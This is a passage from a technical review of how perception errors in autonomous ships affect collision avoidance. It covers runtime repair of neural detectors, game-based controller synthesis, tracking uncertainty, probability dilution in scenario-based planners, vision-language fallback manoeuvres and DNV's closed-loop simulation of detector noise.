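*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) adds monitoring and repair to the robot example. At regular intervals, the system compares 1,000 recent predictions with the true outcomes. If fewer than 90% are right, or the robot breaks its safety or time requirement, the system retrains the network with its recorded mistakes. It accepts the new network only if its accuracy is at least 80%. It then measures the new error rates, puts them into the Markov chain and recomputes the controller's settings. A second copy of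 the network keeps the robot running during the repair, and the two copies swap roles afterwards.

Fan and Lin tested this in simulation over about 150,000 steps. They deliberately trained the first network on inputs from a tiny part of the possible range. In one experiment, later inputs came from the whole range, and in the other they wandered through it. The two baselines were random guessing and the original network without repair.

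| Later inputs | Method | Correct predictions | Safety | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 s |
| Whole range | No repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 s |
| Whole range | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 s |
| Wandering | Repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 s |
| Wandering | No repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 s |
| Wandering | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 s |

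With repair, the robot met its 90% safety requirement on average in both experiments, though performance fluctuated when the inputs drifted. Without repair, it was less safe than with random guesses, even though its predictions were right more often. This can happen because random guessing gives a warning for half of all collision courses, though it also causes many unnecessary stops, while a more accurate network can still miss more than half of the collision courses.

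Both baselines are weak. A more useful baseline would have kept the old network and recomputed only the controller, which would have shown how much each step contributed to the improvement. Another would have made the robot more cautious whenever the monitor raised an alarm, without retraining.

The model itself can also be wrong, as appears to have happened in Fan and Lin's worked example. After a shift, the network misses 92% of collision courses instead of 5%, and they report that safety falls from 93.51% to 78.78%. The formula for P gives 98.7% and 79.1% for the same error rates. Their figures match a model in which the "collision course" label stays on after the robot waits, so driving on counts as a collision even if the other robot has left by the next observation. A model checker would not detect such a mistake because it analyses the model as written.

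The model also keeps the share of collision courses at 25%, although they make up 8% of the example's first data set and 52% of the later one. If 52% reflected the real traffic, safety after the shift would be 58% instead of 79%. So updating the network's error rates is not enough when the traffic has also changed.

The method is difficult to use on a ship because it requires true outcomes. The robot's simulator can determine whether a collision would have happened, but once a ship at sea has turned away, that outcome can't be observed directly. Software could estimate it from the other vessel's later track, but not for a boat that no sensor detected. Even if every approach could supply a label, collecting 1,000 labels at ten a day would take 100 days. Each repaired network would also differ from the one that an auditor had approved, and the VerifAI procedure described earlier covers only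 networks whose weights stay fixed.

### Ship encounters as games

Some researchers have synthesised ship controllers, but they assume perfect detection. *Formal Verification of COLREG-Based Navigation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén, 2020) models a crossing under Rule 15 as a game in which own ship must give way. The other vessel usually holds its course and speed but may behave differently. Own ship can change speed or steer through extra waypoints, and the model assigns a fuel cost to each choice.

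UPPAAL STRATEGO, a tool that combines model checking with reinforcement learning, first found a strategy under which no possible sequence of events in the model leads to a collision. It then searched the safe strategies for one that uses little fuel. In the simulated runs, own ship was more likely to change course than speed, with or without wind.

The preference for changing course arises because the model assigns the highest fuel cost to changing speed. The safety result is stronger, but it applies to a model with only two ships and simple rules of motion, in which speed, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 10.

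In the model, own ship detects the other vessel whenever that vessel is within the sensor's range. Shokri-Manninen and colleagues leave out sensor errors because they expect backup sensors and error correction to ensure that ships notice each other in time. That may be reasonable for two large ships with AIS and strong radar echoes, but not for a small plastic boat that only the camera can see. The model represents bad weather as wind, which pushes the ship sideways and increases its fuel use but does not affect what it detects.

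Adding detector errors would change the kind of guarantee that is possible. If the detector can miss a vessel on any look, it could miss it on every look, and no strategy that relies on detection can rule out a collision in that case, however unlikely. The requirement would therefore have to limit the probability of a collision, as in DeepDECS. A simpler but partial fix would be to shorten the sensor's range in the model to the distance at which the detector finds nearly every vessel. This range could be set separately for haze.

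A later paper by the same researchers, *Formal Development of Multi-vessel Navigation of Maritime Autonomous Systems using UPPAAL STRATEGO*, extends the game to several vessels and to head-on meetings under Rule 14. It assumes that each vessel can observe the others' actions through sensors and radio, and it reports no numerical results.

A game can also include the neural network. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, by Yan, Santos and colleagues, does this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The network uses two successive positions of the pedestrian to predict whether the pedestrian is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car knows only this prediction and its own speed, while the pedestrian knows everything and acts in the worst possible way for the car.

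The software calculates exactly which pedestrian positions lead to each prediction, so it doesn't need an average error rate. If the network is always wrong about one place beside the road, the worst-case pedestrian can be there, which describes a repeatable blind spot better than a random error would. But the network takes only four numbers as input. The same kind of calculation for a full camera image would be vastly larger, and it would also need a model of how each ship looks in the image.

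### Four simplifications and possible remedies

A model with only two discrete states, "collision course" and "clear", assigns the same miss rate to a boat at 300 m as to one at 3 km. Adding detail quickly increases the number of states. Ten bands of range, 12 of bearing, five vessel types and four kinds of weather give 2,400 states for one vessel and 1.44 million for two in the same weather. Yan and colleagues point out that the boundaries between a network's predictions may not match the boundaries of such a grid.

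A range band's average miss rate can also hide a much higher rate in part of the band. An average of 5% between 1 and 2 km could mean 1% at the near edge and 15% at the far edge, which an approaching vessel reaches first. Using the highest rate in each band would be safer, but the ship would slow down more often. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) makes a related criticism, that an earlier method calculated confidence intervals for perception errors but ignored the mismatch between discrete models and continuous sensing.

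The robot's model draws a new, independent error each time the robot looks. Suppose the ship in the invented case holds its course only after two checked "clear" results in a row. If the errors were independent, the risk would be 0.1 × 0.016² = 0.000026. If low sun hid the same boat both times, the risk would stay at 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.0016, over 60 times higher. Waiting a few seconds for a second result may therefore add almost no safety.

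A Markov chain can represent lasting errors if the developer adds a state such as "hidden by glare" and measures how long it lasts. If half of the boats missed at the first look were missed again at the second, the risk would be 0.0008. The developer needs recordings of whole encounters to measure how long errors last, because separate images cannot show whether the detector misses the same boat twice.

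One set of error rates, measured on a fixed test set, cannot describe all weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate model of perception errors for each environmental condition, estimated from recorded sensor data. In the invented case, if the miss rates were 2% in clear air and 10% in haze, the cautious controller would have a risk of 0.0016 in clear air and 0.008 in haze. With haze one-tenth of the time, the average risk would be 0.0022, which meets the limit of 0.003 even though the risk in haze is well above it.

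A controller that can recognise haze reliably could be more cautious in it. If it can't, the developer can use the worst error rates all the time and accept more delays. With either choice, the model can still be wrong in conditions missing from the recordings.

The controller's design treats the detector's error rates as known, but a measured miss rate is only an estimate. If the system missed 4 of 200 collision courses, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 4.5%. At that rate, the cautious controller's risk would be 0.0036, above the limit of 0.003. With 40 misses in 2,000, the upper bound falls to about 2.6% and the risk to 0.0021, which meets the limit.

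*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds this uncertainty into the model with an interval Markov decision process, which replaces single probabilities with confidence intervals so that the analysis can cover every value inside them. The intervals account for limited test data from the operating conditions, but not for a shift in those conditions.

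Another approach is to account for the network's uncertainty in each situation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) turns the network's output into a set of possible states, and a safety filter called a shield uses the whole set to decide which actions to allow. If the set contained both "clear" and "collision course", a strict shield would not let the ship proceed as if the way were clear. The model still needs measured probabilities of each set appearing in each true situation, and these can change at sea, as a miss rate can.

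## How do manoeuvre planners use uncertain tracks?

A controller synthesised in advance relies on error rates that the developer has measured. Many collision avoidance systems instead use tracks to search for a manoeuvre during the voyage, without a formal guarantee. Ideally, each track comes with a measure of how wrong it may be.

### From detections to a track

The Kalman filter, a common tracking method, repeatedly predicts where a vessel should be now from its last estimated position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the latest detection.

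Suppose the filter predicts that a boat is 2,000 m away, with a standard deviation of 100 m. The detector places the boat at 2,200 m, and its range errors have a standard deviation of 200 m. The filter gives the detection a weight of

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and R is the variance of the detector's error. Here K is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the detection, to 2,040 m. The variance falls to (1 − K)·P = 8,000, which is a standard deviation of 89 m. It grows again before the next detection because the boat's velocity is also uncertain.

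In two dimensions, a covariance matrix replaces the single variance. It holds the variance in each direction and how much the errors vary together. For a camera, which measures bearing much more accurately than range, the region of uncertainty is a long, thin ellipse.

The formula for the new variance does not include the detection's value. A detection far from the prediction therefore reduces the stated uncertainty just as much as one close to the prediction, unless the tracker rejects the distant detection as belonging to another object. If the developer sets R too low, the filter will report too small a covariance.

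The standard filter also assumes that the detector's errors average to zero and are independent from frame to frame. Averaging 100 range measurements with independent errors would reduce a standard deviation of 200 m to 20 m. If errors one second apart have a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 100 seconds of video reduces it only to about 83 m. A constant error is worse because averaging does not remove it. If the assumed camera tilt is consistently wrong by 0.1°, the boat's estimated position stays hundreds of metres off while the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks.

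Trackers often treat missed detections as independent too. If low sun hides a boat for a few seconds, a tracker could therefore treat several misses in a row as evidence that the boat has gone, and delete its track.

### Scenario-based model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) simulates several possible actions, starts the best one and soon repeats the calculation. In 2016, Johansen and colleagues published a version for ships, known as scenario-based or simulation-based MPC. Jose and colleagues used it in their study of explanations.

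The planner starts with a set of candidate manoeuvres. Each adds a constant offset to the autopilot's course and speed, such as 30° to starboard or half speed. For each candidate, the planner simulates own ship's path, predicts the paths of the other ships and adds up seven penalties. One covers collision risk, two cover COLREGs compliance and transitions, two cover departures from the planned course and speed, and two cover changes from the previous course and speed. The ship follows the candidate with the lowest total for five seconds before the planner runs again.

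Frequent replanning lets the ship respond to new detections, but a noisy track could also make the planner switch repeatedly between manoeuvres. Rule 8 discourages such a series of small alterations, and the penalty for changing course or speed helps prevent them. In *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019), Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues describe a related planner designed to tolerate noisy tracks. They tested it at full scale in the Trondheimsfjord in 2017 using radar tracks, so the tests do not show how it would handle a camera detector's errors.

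The planner also has to predict what the other ships will do. The simplest assumption is that they hold course and speed. *Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (2020) considers several possible intentions for each ship, but assumes that the planner is given the ship's next waypoint and how often ships obey the rules. Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025) point out that such predictions usually depend on own ship's interpretation of the situation. For instance, if a ferry turns to avoid a dinghy that own ship has not detected, the planner may wrongly infer that the ferry is ignoring the rules.

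### Where track uncertainty enters

A probabilistic planner also uses each track's covariance, mainly to calculate the penalty for collision risk. *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC* (2020) describes a planner that estimates collision probability from the uncertainty in both position and velocity.

The uncertainty in velocity often matters more. Let σ_p and σ_v be the standard deviations of the position and velocity errors, measured across the direction of relative motion. If these errors are independent, the standard deviation of the predicted miss distance is

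σ = √(σ_p² + (TCPA·σ_v)²)

With σ_p = 20 m and σ_v = 0.5 m/s, σ is about 200 m when the closest approach is 400 seconds away and about 100 m when it is 200 seconds away. Waiting therefore gives the planner a better estimate but less room to manoeuvre.

A planner can turn this uncertainty into a probability by drawing many possible tracks at random and counting how many come too close. *Uncertainty Management in a Scenario-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance*, a thesis, recommends at least 1,000 samples for each estimate and found the method too slow for real-time use. Even with 1,000 samples, an estimate of 6.7% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Running the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor can save time.

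### When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

For a single encounter, a formula can replace the random samples. Suppose the tracks imply that own ship will pass 300 m astern of another vessel, and the planner requires at least 150 m. The miss distance has a sign, positive for passing astern and negative for passing ahead, so the ships come too close if its true value lies between −150 and 150 m. If the error is normally distributed, the probability of this is

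P = Φ((150 − 300)/σ) − Φ((−150 − 300)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of miss distance | Probability of passing within 150 m |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.1% |
| 100 m | 6.7% |
| 200 m | 21% |
| 286 m | 24% (the maximum) |
| 1,000 m | 11% |

The first three rows show how an overconfident detector makes the planner underestimate risk. Suppose haze doubles the true standard deviation from 100 to 200 m, but the tracker still uses the error variance measured in clear weather. The planner calculates a risk of 6.7% when it should calculate 21%. If it manoeuvres only when the risk exceeds 10%, it will hold its course.

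The last row shows a different problem, which is that greater uncertainty can lower the computed risk. When the standard deviation rises from 286 to 1,000 m, the computed risk falls by more than half, because the true miss distance could now lie anywhere within a few kilometres and the dangerous 300 m is only a small part of that range.

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) analyse this effect for satellites, where it is known as probability dilution. They accept the mathematics but argue that the result is an unsafe measure of risk. To see why in the ship example, suppose the two vessels are on a collision course and σ is 1,000 m. The highest collision probability the formula can give is 12%, when the estimated miss distance is zero. The planner will therefore put the chance of a safe passage at 88% or more, whatever the sensors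 measure. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence.

Either problem can change the manoeuvre that a planner chooses. The next table uses the earlier crossing encounter, in which the ships will collide if neither manoeuvres. The costs are invented, with one point for each percentage point of collision risk, and the table assumes the same standard deviation for every candidate.

| Candidate | Passing distance | Cost of deviation and rule-breaking | Total if σ = 100 m | Total if σ = 200 m | Total if σ = 1,000 m |
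|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 m | 0 | 86.6 | 54.7 | **11.9** |
| 15° to starboard | 370 m astern | 2 | **3.4** | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| 30° to starboard | 730 m astern | 5 | 5.0 | **5.2** | 14.1 |
| 30° to port | 730 m ahead | 25 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 34.1 |
| Half speed | 890 m astern | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. If the true standard deviation is 200 m, the planner should turn by 30°. If the tracker reports 100 m instead, the planner turns by only 15° and computes a risk of 1.4%, when the real risk is 13%. With a standard deviation of 1,000 m, it holds its course towards the other ship, because turning would reduce the computed risk by too little to outweigh the penalty for turning.

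### Remedies for probability dilution

Balch and colleagues recommend acting whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects' estimated positions overlap. In the ship example, the planner would calculate a 95% range for the miss distance, extending 1.96 standard deviations (σ) either side of the estimate, and manoeuvre if any of that range lies within 150 m. For an estimate of 300 m, this happens once σ exceeds 77 m, and a larger σ can never cancel the manoeuvre. If the covariance is correct and the ships will pass too close, the test fails to trigger a manoeuvre at most 5% of the time.

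This test can require a very large passing distance. With σ = 200 m, the ship needs an estimated passing distance of 542 m, which either the 30° turn or the reduction to half speed provides. With σ = 1,000 m, it needs 2,110 m, which none of the candidates in the table provides. The planner then needs a separate response, such as slowing down while the tracker collects more detections.

Other researchers have proposed risk measures that never fall as uncertainty grows. A simple measure would take the highest probability given by any standard deviation up to the reported value. In the example, this risk would stay at 24% for every σ above 286 m. Balch and colleagues object that most of this work treats dilution as wrong because it is counterintuitive, without explaining why it misleads.

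Some satellite operators use very low thresholds instead. A NASA group monitors every encounter with a computed collision probability above one in ten million and treats those above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues doubt that low thresholds solve the underlying problem. With a threshold of 0.044%, the ship would have to manoeuvre for any σ between 45 m and about 270 km. Dilution would then no longer matter in practice, but the ship would manoeuvre very often.

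None of these remedies corrects an overconfident detector. If the tracker outputs a standard deviation of 50 m when the true value is 200 m, the 95% range runs from 202 to 398 m and the ship holds its course.

### A controller trained with sensor noise

Most earlier ship studies that dealt with sensor noise tried to filter it out before planning. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris instead used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a neural network that sets the rudder angle directly from the raw measurements (*Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, 2024).

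The simulated vessel is a 175 m container ship travelling at about 10 m/s along a straight path, which is blocked by one stationary circular obstacle with a radius of 100 m. A lidar measures distances in 41 directions, up to 1,341 m away. In each training run, Lee and colleagues added normally distributed errors to these distances, with a variance chosen at random between 0 and 25 m² (a standard deviation of up to 5 m). They trained one controller with the variance as an extra input and one without it.

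They then raised the noise until the ship failed one of two tests. The ship had to be within 12.7 m of its path when it first detected the obstacle, and the lidar had to stay more than 12.7 m from the obstacle throughout.

The controller that received the variance met both limits at variances up to 58 m², 132% above the training maximum of 25 m². The other controller failed at 44 m², 76% above the maximum. As standard deviations, these are 7.6 and 6.6 m, only 52% and 33% above the training maximum of 5 m.

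The two percentages also refer to different failures. The controller that received the variance failed by leaving its path too early, before it had detected the obstacle, but it still passed at a safe distance by the study's definition. The other controller failed by coming too close to the obstacle. The table gives the smallest distance between the lidar and the obstacle.

| Noise variance | Controller told the variance | Controller not told |
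|---|---|---|
| 0 m² | 40.4 m | 31.8 m |
| 20 m² | 42.9 m | 19.6 m |
| 40 m² | 53.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 50 m² | 58.1 m | 11.4 m |

As the noise increased, the controller that received the variance generally gave the obstacle more room, while the one without it gave less. Comparing only the 132% and 76% figures therefore understates the difference in collision safety.

Lee and colleagues also gave the first controller a reported variance of zero when the true variance was 25 m². It steered much as it had with a perfect sensor, but more erratically. Its caution depended on the reported variance rather than the actual measurement noise, so in use, a system that underestimated its own noise would remove that caution.

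The 12.7 m safety limit is weak because it is measured from the lidar in the middle of the ship and is only half the ship's width, so a ship could pass the test with its side almost touching the obstacle. The test also does not check the bow and stern, which are nearly 90 m from the lidar. Lee and colleagues report one value for each noise level, with no spread over repeated runs. They acknowledge that they tested only one stationary obstacle without wind or waves, and added noise only to distances, not angles. Even their largest errors are small compared with a camera's range error of 200 m at 2 km.

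### Choosing a fallback manoeuvre with a vision-language model

Some hazards depend on what an object means as well as where it is. A blue-and-white flag on a buoy can mean that divers are underwater nearby, so a planner that treats the buoy as a small obstacle may pass much too close. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise such hazards and choose a short manoeuvre to keep the vessel safe until a remote operator takes over. The paper cites an experiment on inland vessels in which a takeover could last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations.

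The Semantic Lookout system starts after an alert. A segmentation network marks which pixels in a single camera image are water, and the software draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water. The model receives the image with the numbered paths and chooses either a path or holding position. If it fails to answer properly, the vessel holds position. The operator can override the choice at any time with a joystick.

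The test set contains 40 harbour scenes, with ten each of divers' flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, but Christensen and colleagues used an image generator to add the fires and signs. They first had another language model score how well each model described the hazard, its implications and a safe response, by comparing the answers with descriptions written by people. A version of GPT-5 got the best score, 0.87 out of 1, but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six.

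Choosing a specific path was harder. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60% accepted it. The best model, another version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes when Christensen and colleagues took the majority of three answers. Each answer took about 16 seconds. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52–80% for the model and 35–65% for the starboard rule). The comparison also favours the model, because its setting was the best of about 20 tried on the same scenes.

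In simulated runs on the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 m further from the fire in a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 m closer. The distances are small partly because the vessel moved at one knot.

The models failed most often on the real hazards, which were divers' flags and people in the water. Of the answers about flags, 64% fell into the worst-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. The models often missed flags and distant people or mistook them for buoys. Some answers gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without identifying the hazard, so an operator could wrongly assume that the model had identified it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the fires and signs, which were artificial, may have been easier to recognise.

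They also ran the system five times in a harbour on milliAmpere, a 5 m research ferry, with a diver's flag present. Each time, the model chose a path, and an operator then took over and docked safely. But the team raised the alerts by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to answer. A merchant ship at 10 m/s would cover 300 m in that time, and it could not hold position as the ferry can with its four steerable thrusters.

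Christensen and colleagues separately tested an automatic alert that turns each image into a one-sentence description and measures how much that sentence differs from descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It flagged all ten artificial hazards and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. If that 4% rate held at sea, an alert processing one image every one or two seconds would give a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average.

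### What each approach needs from the detector

The three approaches need different information from the sensors and the software that interprets them.

| | Probabilistic scenario-based MPC | Lee and colleagues' controller | Semantic Lookout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position and velocity of each vessel | Distances in 41 directions | Which pixels are water |
| Uncertainty | Covariance of each track | Noise variance | Not used |
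| Type of object | Needed to apply Rule 18 | Not used | Recognised by the model itself |
| Effect of a missed boat | No collision cost for that boat | Same input as open water | The model may still see it, but only after an alert |

Of the three methods, scenario-based MPC places the greatest demands on the detector, because it needs a separate track for every vessel, with each box matched to the right ship. But it is the only one that applies the COLREGs to moving traffic. Lee and colleagues' controller doesn't need to identify objects or match detections to ships, but it has only been shown to avoid a stationary circle.

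Semantic Lookout doesn't need the ship detector to have a class for a diver's flag or a burning boat, but it does depend on the segmentation network. If that network labels a low grey dinghy as water, one of the paths offered to the model could run through the dinghy. The model might detect the dinghy and choose another path, but Christensen and colleagues did not test this.

A developer could make the assumed detector error increase as a visibility sensor measures slowly thickening haze. Scenario-based MPC could then keep further from the ships it still tracks, provided that its risk measure does not fall as uncertainty grows. The vision-language model works from the same camera image as the detector, so it would probably also miss a dinghy that had already faded from that image.

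## How is detector error turned into collision risk?

A planner's choice also affects the ship's next sensor input. If an error in a track makes own ship turn, the other vessel's range and position in the camera image change, so the next error will differ too. Recorded video cannot show this effect because the images stay the same whatever the planner does. In closed-loop simulation, the ship's manoeuvres determine its next input, so a developer can follow an error through to the distance at which the ships pass.

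### The DNV experiment

*Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop simulator that DNV built to measure how errors in the perceived positions of other ships affect collision avoidance. DNV is a Norwegian classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks that they comply.

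At each time step, the simulator adds a random error to the other ship's true position instead of simulating a camera and detector. The error is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A tracker smooths the noisy positions. A simplified form of scenario-based predictive control then chooses a manoeuvre, and a model of a ferry calculates how own ship responds to its rudder and engines. The next step starts from the new positions.

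Løvoll and colleagues simulated a head-on meeting and a crossing, running each 1,000 times at every noise level. They recorded the DCPA and the number of course changes above 10°, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

| | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean DCPA without noise | 374 m | 358 m |
| Mean DCPA with noise | about 365 m when σ is above 15 m | about 330 m when σ is 8 m or more |
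| Large course changes without noise | about 3 | about 7 |
| Effect of noise on course changes | More when σ is above 9 m | A larger increase than head-on |

The mean passing distance fell by 8% in the crossing and 2% in the head-on meeting, so on average the ships still passed well clear. The spread between runs also grew, so in some runs the ships passed closer than the mean suggests. The seven large course changes in a noise-free crossing are hard to reconcile with Rule 8, and Løvoll and colleagues say they probably reflect a weakness of the planner.

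Noise in the detected positions can cause extra turns because the planner also needs the other ship's velocity, which the tracker calculates from those positions. Suppose σ is 20 m in each direction and the tracker uses two positions 10 seconds apart. The velocity error then has a standard deviation of 20·√2/10, or 2.8 m/s. Over the 400 seconds to closest approach in the earlier crossing example, this shifts the predicted position by about 1,100 m, enough to change the preferred manoeuvre from one calculation to the next. Fitting a straight line through 60 positions, one per second, cuts the error in predicted position to about 60 m. But if the other ship turns, the fitted line takes about a minute to match its new velocity.

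### From a curve to a requirement

DNV wanted to find out how accurate a situational awareness system needs to be. A developer would set a limit on the outcome, such as a mean DCPA of at least 345 m, and then find the noise level at which the simulated mean falls to that limit. If the mean in the crossing fell linearly from 358 m with no noise to 330 m at σ = 8 m, it would reach 345 m at a σ of about 3.7 m. The mean in the head-on meeting stays above 345 m at every noise level that Løvoll and colleagues discuss, so the crossing would determine the requirement.

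The developer could then test the situational awareness system separately, by comparing the positions it reports for a test boat with those from a satellite receiver on board. This is much easier than arranging thousands of near-collisions at sea. The result might also show that the requirement is unrealistic. At 2 km, the bearing error of 0.5–1° listed earlier for X-band radar shifts a ship's reported position sideways by 17 to 35 m. A developer who cannot buy a better sensor would have to smooth the tracks more or make the planner keep a larger distance from other ships.

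However, a mean is a poor basis for such a requirement. If passing distances are normally distributed around 330 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, fewer than one run in 100 million comes within 150 m. With a standard deviation of 100 m, about 3.6% of runs come that close. The developer should therefore limit the share of runs that come too close. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without such a case show only that the share is below about 0.3%, but simulation makes it practical to do many more runs.

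A requirement found this way applies only to the planner, ship and encounters tested. Løvoll and colleagues found that the planner's settings strongly affect the results. For example, replanning more often makes the planner more sensitive to changes in the detections. They also note that their experiment covered only two encounters in calm, open water, left out wind, waves, currents and the risk of running aground, and used errors that were not based on measurements of any real sensor or tracker.

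The largest noise level named in the paper is 20 m, which is a plausible error for a ship on radar. In the earlier camera example, however, one pixel corresponded to 200 m at a range of 2 km. The results therefore provide little evidence about a boat that appears only in the camera image.

### Errors that last

Whether the error is constant or random matters as much as its size. Averaging does not remove a constant position error, but such an error leaves the velocity estimate correct, so it does not cause the planner to keep revising its plan. DNV's simulator can add a constant error, but the published results vary only the random noise.

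An error that changes slowly can be worse than either because it looks like real movement. In the crossing example, the other ship starts 2,830 m away and closes at 7.1 m/s. Suppose the assumed camera tilt drifts, steadily adding 200 m to the ship's estimated range over 100 seconds. The ship then appears to close at only 5.1 m/s, and the planner estimates that the closest approach is about 560 seconds away instead of 400. Averaging over a longer period would not help because the drift would continue throughout.

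A normal distribution also leaves out the largest errors. With σ = 20 m, the 300 m error from a wrong radar match described earlier is 15 standard deviations from the mean, so a simulation would essentially never produce it, yet wrong matches were common in NavEYE's narrow channels.

### Missed frames

The same problem is more dangerous with missed detections. If a detector misses a boat in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the boat in ten given consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³.

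Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.95. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.032

or about 3%. This model is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". To keep the overall share of missed frames at 5%, a detected boat must have a 0.26% chance of being missed in the next frame. Gaps then last 20 frames on average. At one frame per second, the chance of at least one gap of ten frames or more during the 400 seconds of the crossing is about one half. With independent misses it is about 4 in 100 billion.

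A third possibility is that the detector finds 19 boats in every frame but never finds the twentieth, perhaps because that boat is a low grey dinghy. The detector's recall over all frames is again 95%.

| How the misses occur | All of ten given frames missed | All 400 frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁵²⁰ |
| In gaps averaging 20 frames | 3% | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One boat in 20 never detected | 5% | 5% |

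These three detectors have the same ordinary recall score but very different collision risks. In the crossing example, an immediate 30° turn gives a passing distance of 730 m, and each second of delay reduces it by about 1.8 m. If the encounter begins in an average detection gap of 20 seconds, the passing distance therefore falls by about 36 m, which is no great danger. If neither the detector nor any other sensor ever finds the boat, own ship never turns, and the vessels collide unless the boat keeps clear.

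The mean passing distance is again a poor measure of collision risk. If one boat in 20 were never detected, one encounter in 20 would end in a collision, but the mean would fall by only 5%, from 730 to about 690 m. That is a smaller proportional fall than in DNV's crossing.

False alarms can also persist from frame to frame. Suppose wave crests and reflections produce a false detection at a given spot in 1% of frames, and the tracker starts a track after three detections in a row. If false detections are independent, the probability that three given consecutive frames produce a false track is one in a million. If each false detection is followed by another with probability 0.9, as might happen with a steady reflection, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9², or about 0.8%. A simulation that assumes independent false alarms would then greatly underestimate how often the ship turns unnecessarily.

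### Fitting the error model to a real detector

To replace these invented numbers, a developer needs recordings of whole encounters with known true positions, for instance from AIS or a test boat. Running the detector on every frame gives a sequence of hits, misses and box errors. If 1,900 of 2,000 missed frames are followed by another miss, the estimated probability that a miss continues is 0.95.

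Those 2,000 frames contain only about 100 separate gaps, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent observations. The average gap could plausibly be anywhere between 17 and 25 frames. Boats that the detector never finds need to be modelled separately, because pooling their frames with the rest would make the gaps look longer for all boats and exclude the possibility that a boat is never detected. The developer would need to record many different boats rather than the same boat for many hours.

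A fitted model can also let errors depend on the situation. For a camera, it makes sense to sample the error in pixels and then convert it to metres. In the earlier range example, 20 m corresponds to 1.6 pixels at 500 m but a tenth of a pixel at 2 km, so DNV's fixed σ would be reasonable for a nearby boat and far too optimistic for a distant one. The chance of missing a boat can also depend on its size, the direction of the sun and the visibility.

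Such a model makes better use of the closed loop because own ship's manoeuvres can affect detection. If a salt patch covers the part of the lens where a boat appears, a turn of 30° may move the boat's image onto clean glass, where the detector can find it. Turning towards a low sun may make the boat harder to detect. DNV's noise is the same in every direction and at every range, so manoeuvring cannot change the quality of own ship's information.

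Løvoll and colleagues plan to add simulated detections, sensor fusion and typical sensor failures. Another option is to render an image at every step and run the actual detector on it, which removes the need for an error model. But the detector may respond differently to rendered boats than to real ones, and thousands of runs take much longer with full images than with a few random numbers. An error model fitted to recordings is reliable only in conditions like those recorded.

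### Simulating a gradual shift

A developer can simulate gradual shift by changing the error model's parameters over a voyage. Salt on the lens hardly changes during a single encounter, so the changes between encounters matter most. The next table gives an invented example in which gaps in detection last longer as salt builds up, while the chance that a gap begins stays at 0.26% per frame.

| Day | Chance that a miss continues | Frames missed | Average gap | Passing distance lost if the encounter begins in an average gap |
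|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 5% | 20 s | 36 m |
| 20 | 0.97 | 8% | 33 s | 61 m |
| 40 | 0.98 | 12% | 50 s | 91 m |
| 60 | 0.99 | 21% | 100 s | 180 m |

From the first row to the last, the chance that a miss continues rises by only four percentage points, but the gaps become five times as long. Running the same encounters at each stage would show the day on which the ship first exceeds its limit on close passes.

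Fog can thicken during a single encounter, so the fog parameters should depend on the simulated visibility instead of the date. The fog tests described earlier suggest a sharp change between 800 and 500 m, but they measured average precision. A developer would need recall and gap lengths for the same images.

The simulation should also include the drift monitor. If the ship breaks her limit on day 40 and the monitor usually raises an alarm on day 50, the monitor is too slow, however few false alarms it gives. Each voyage is also worth running twice, once with a tracker that uses the detector's current error sizes and once with a tracker that still uses the values from day 0. The difference in the number of close passes would show how much a correct uncertainty estimate helps.

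None of DNV's published runs changes the noise during a voyage, so this remains a proposal.

### A Bayesian network for perception failures

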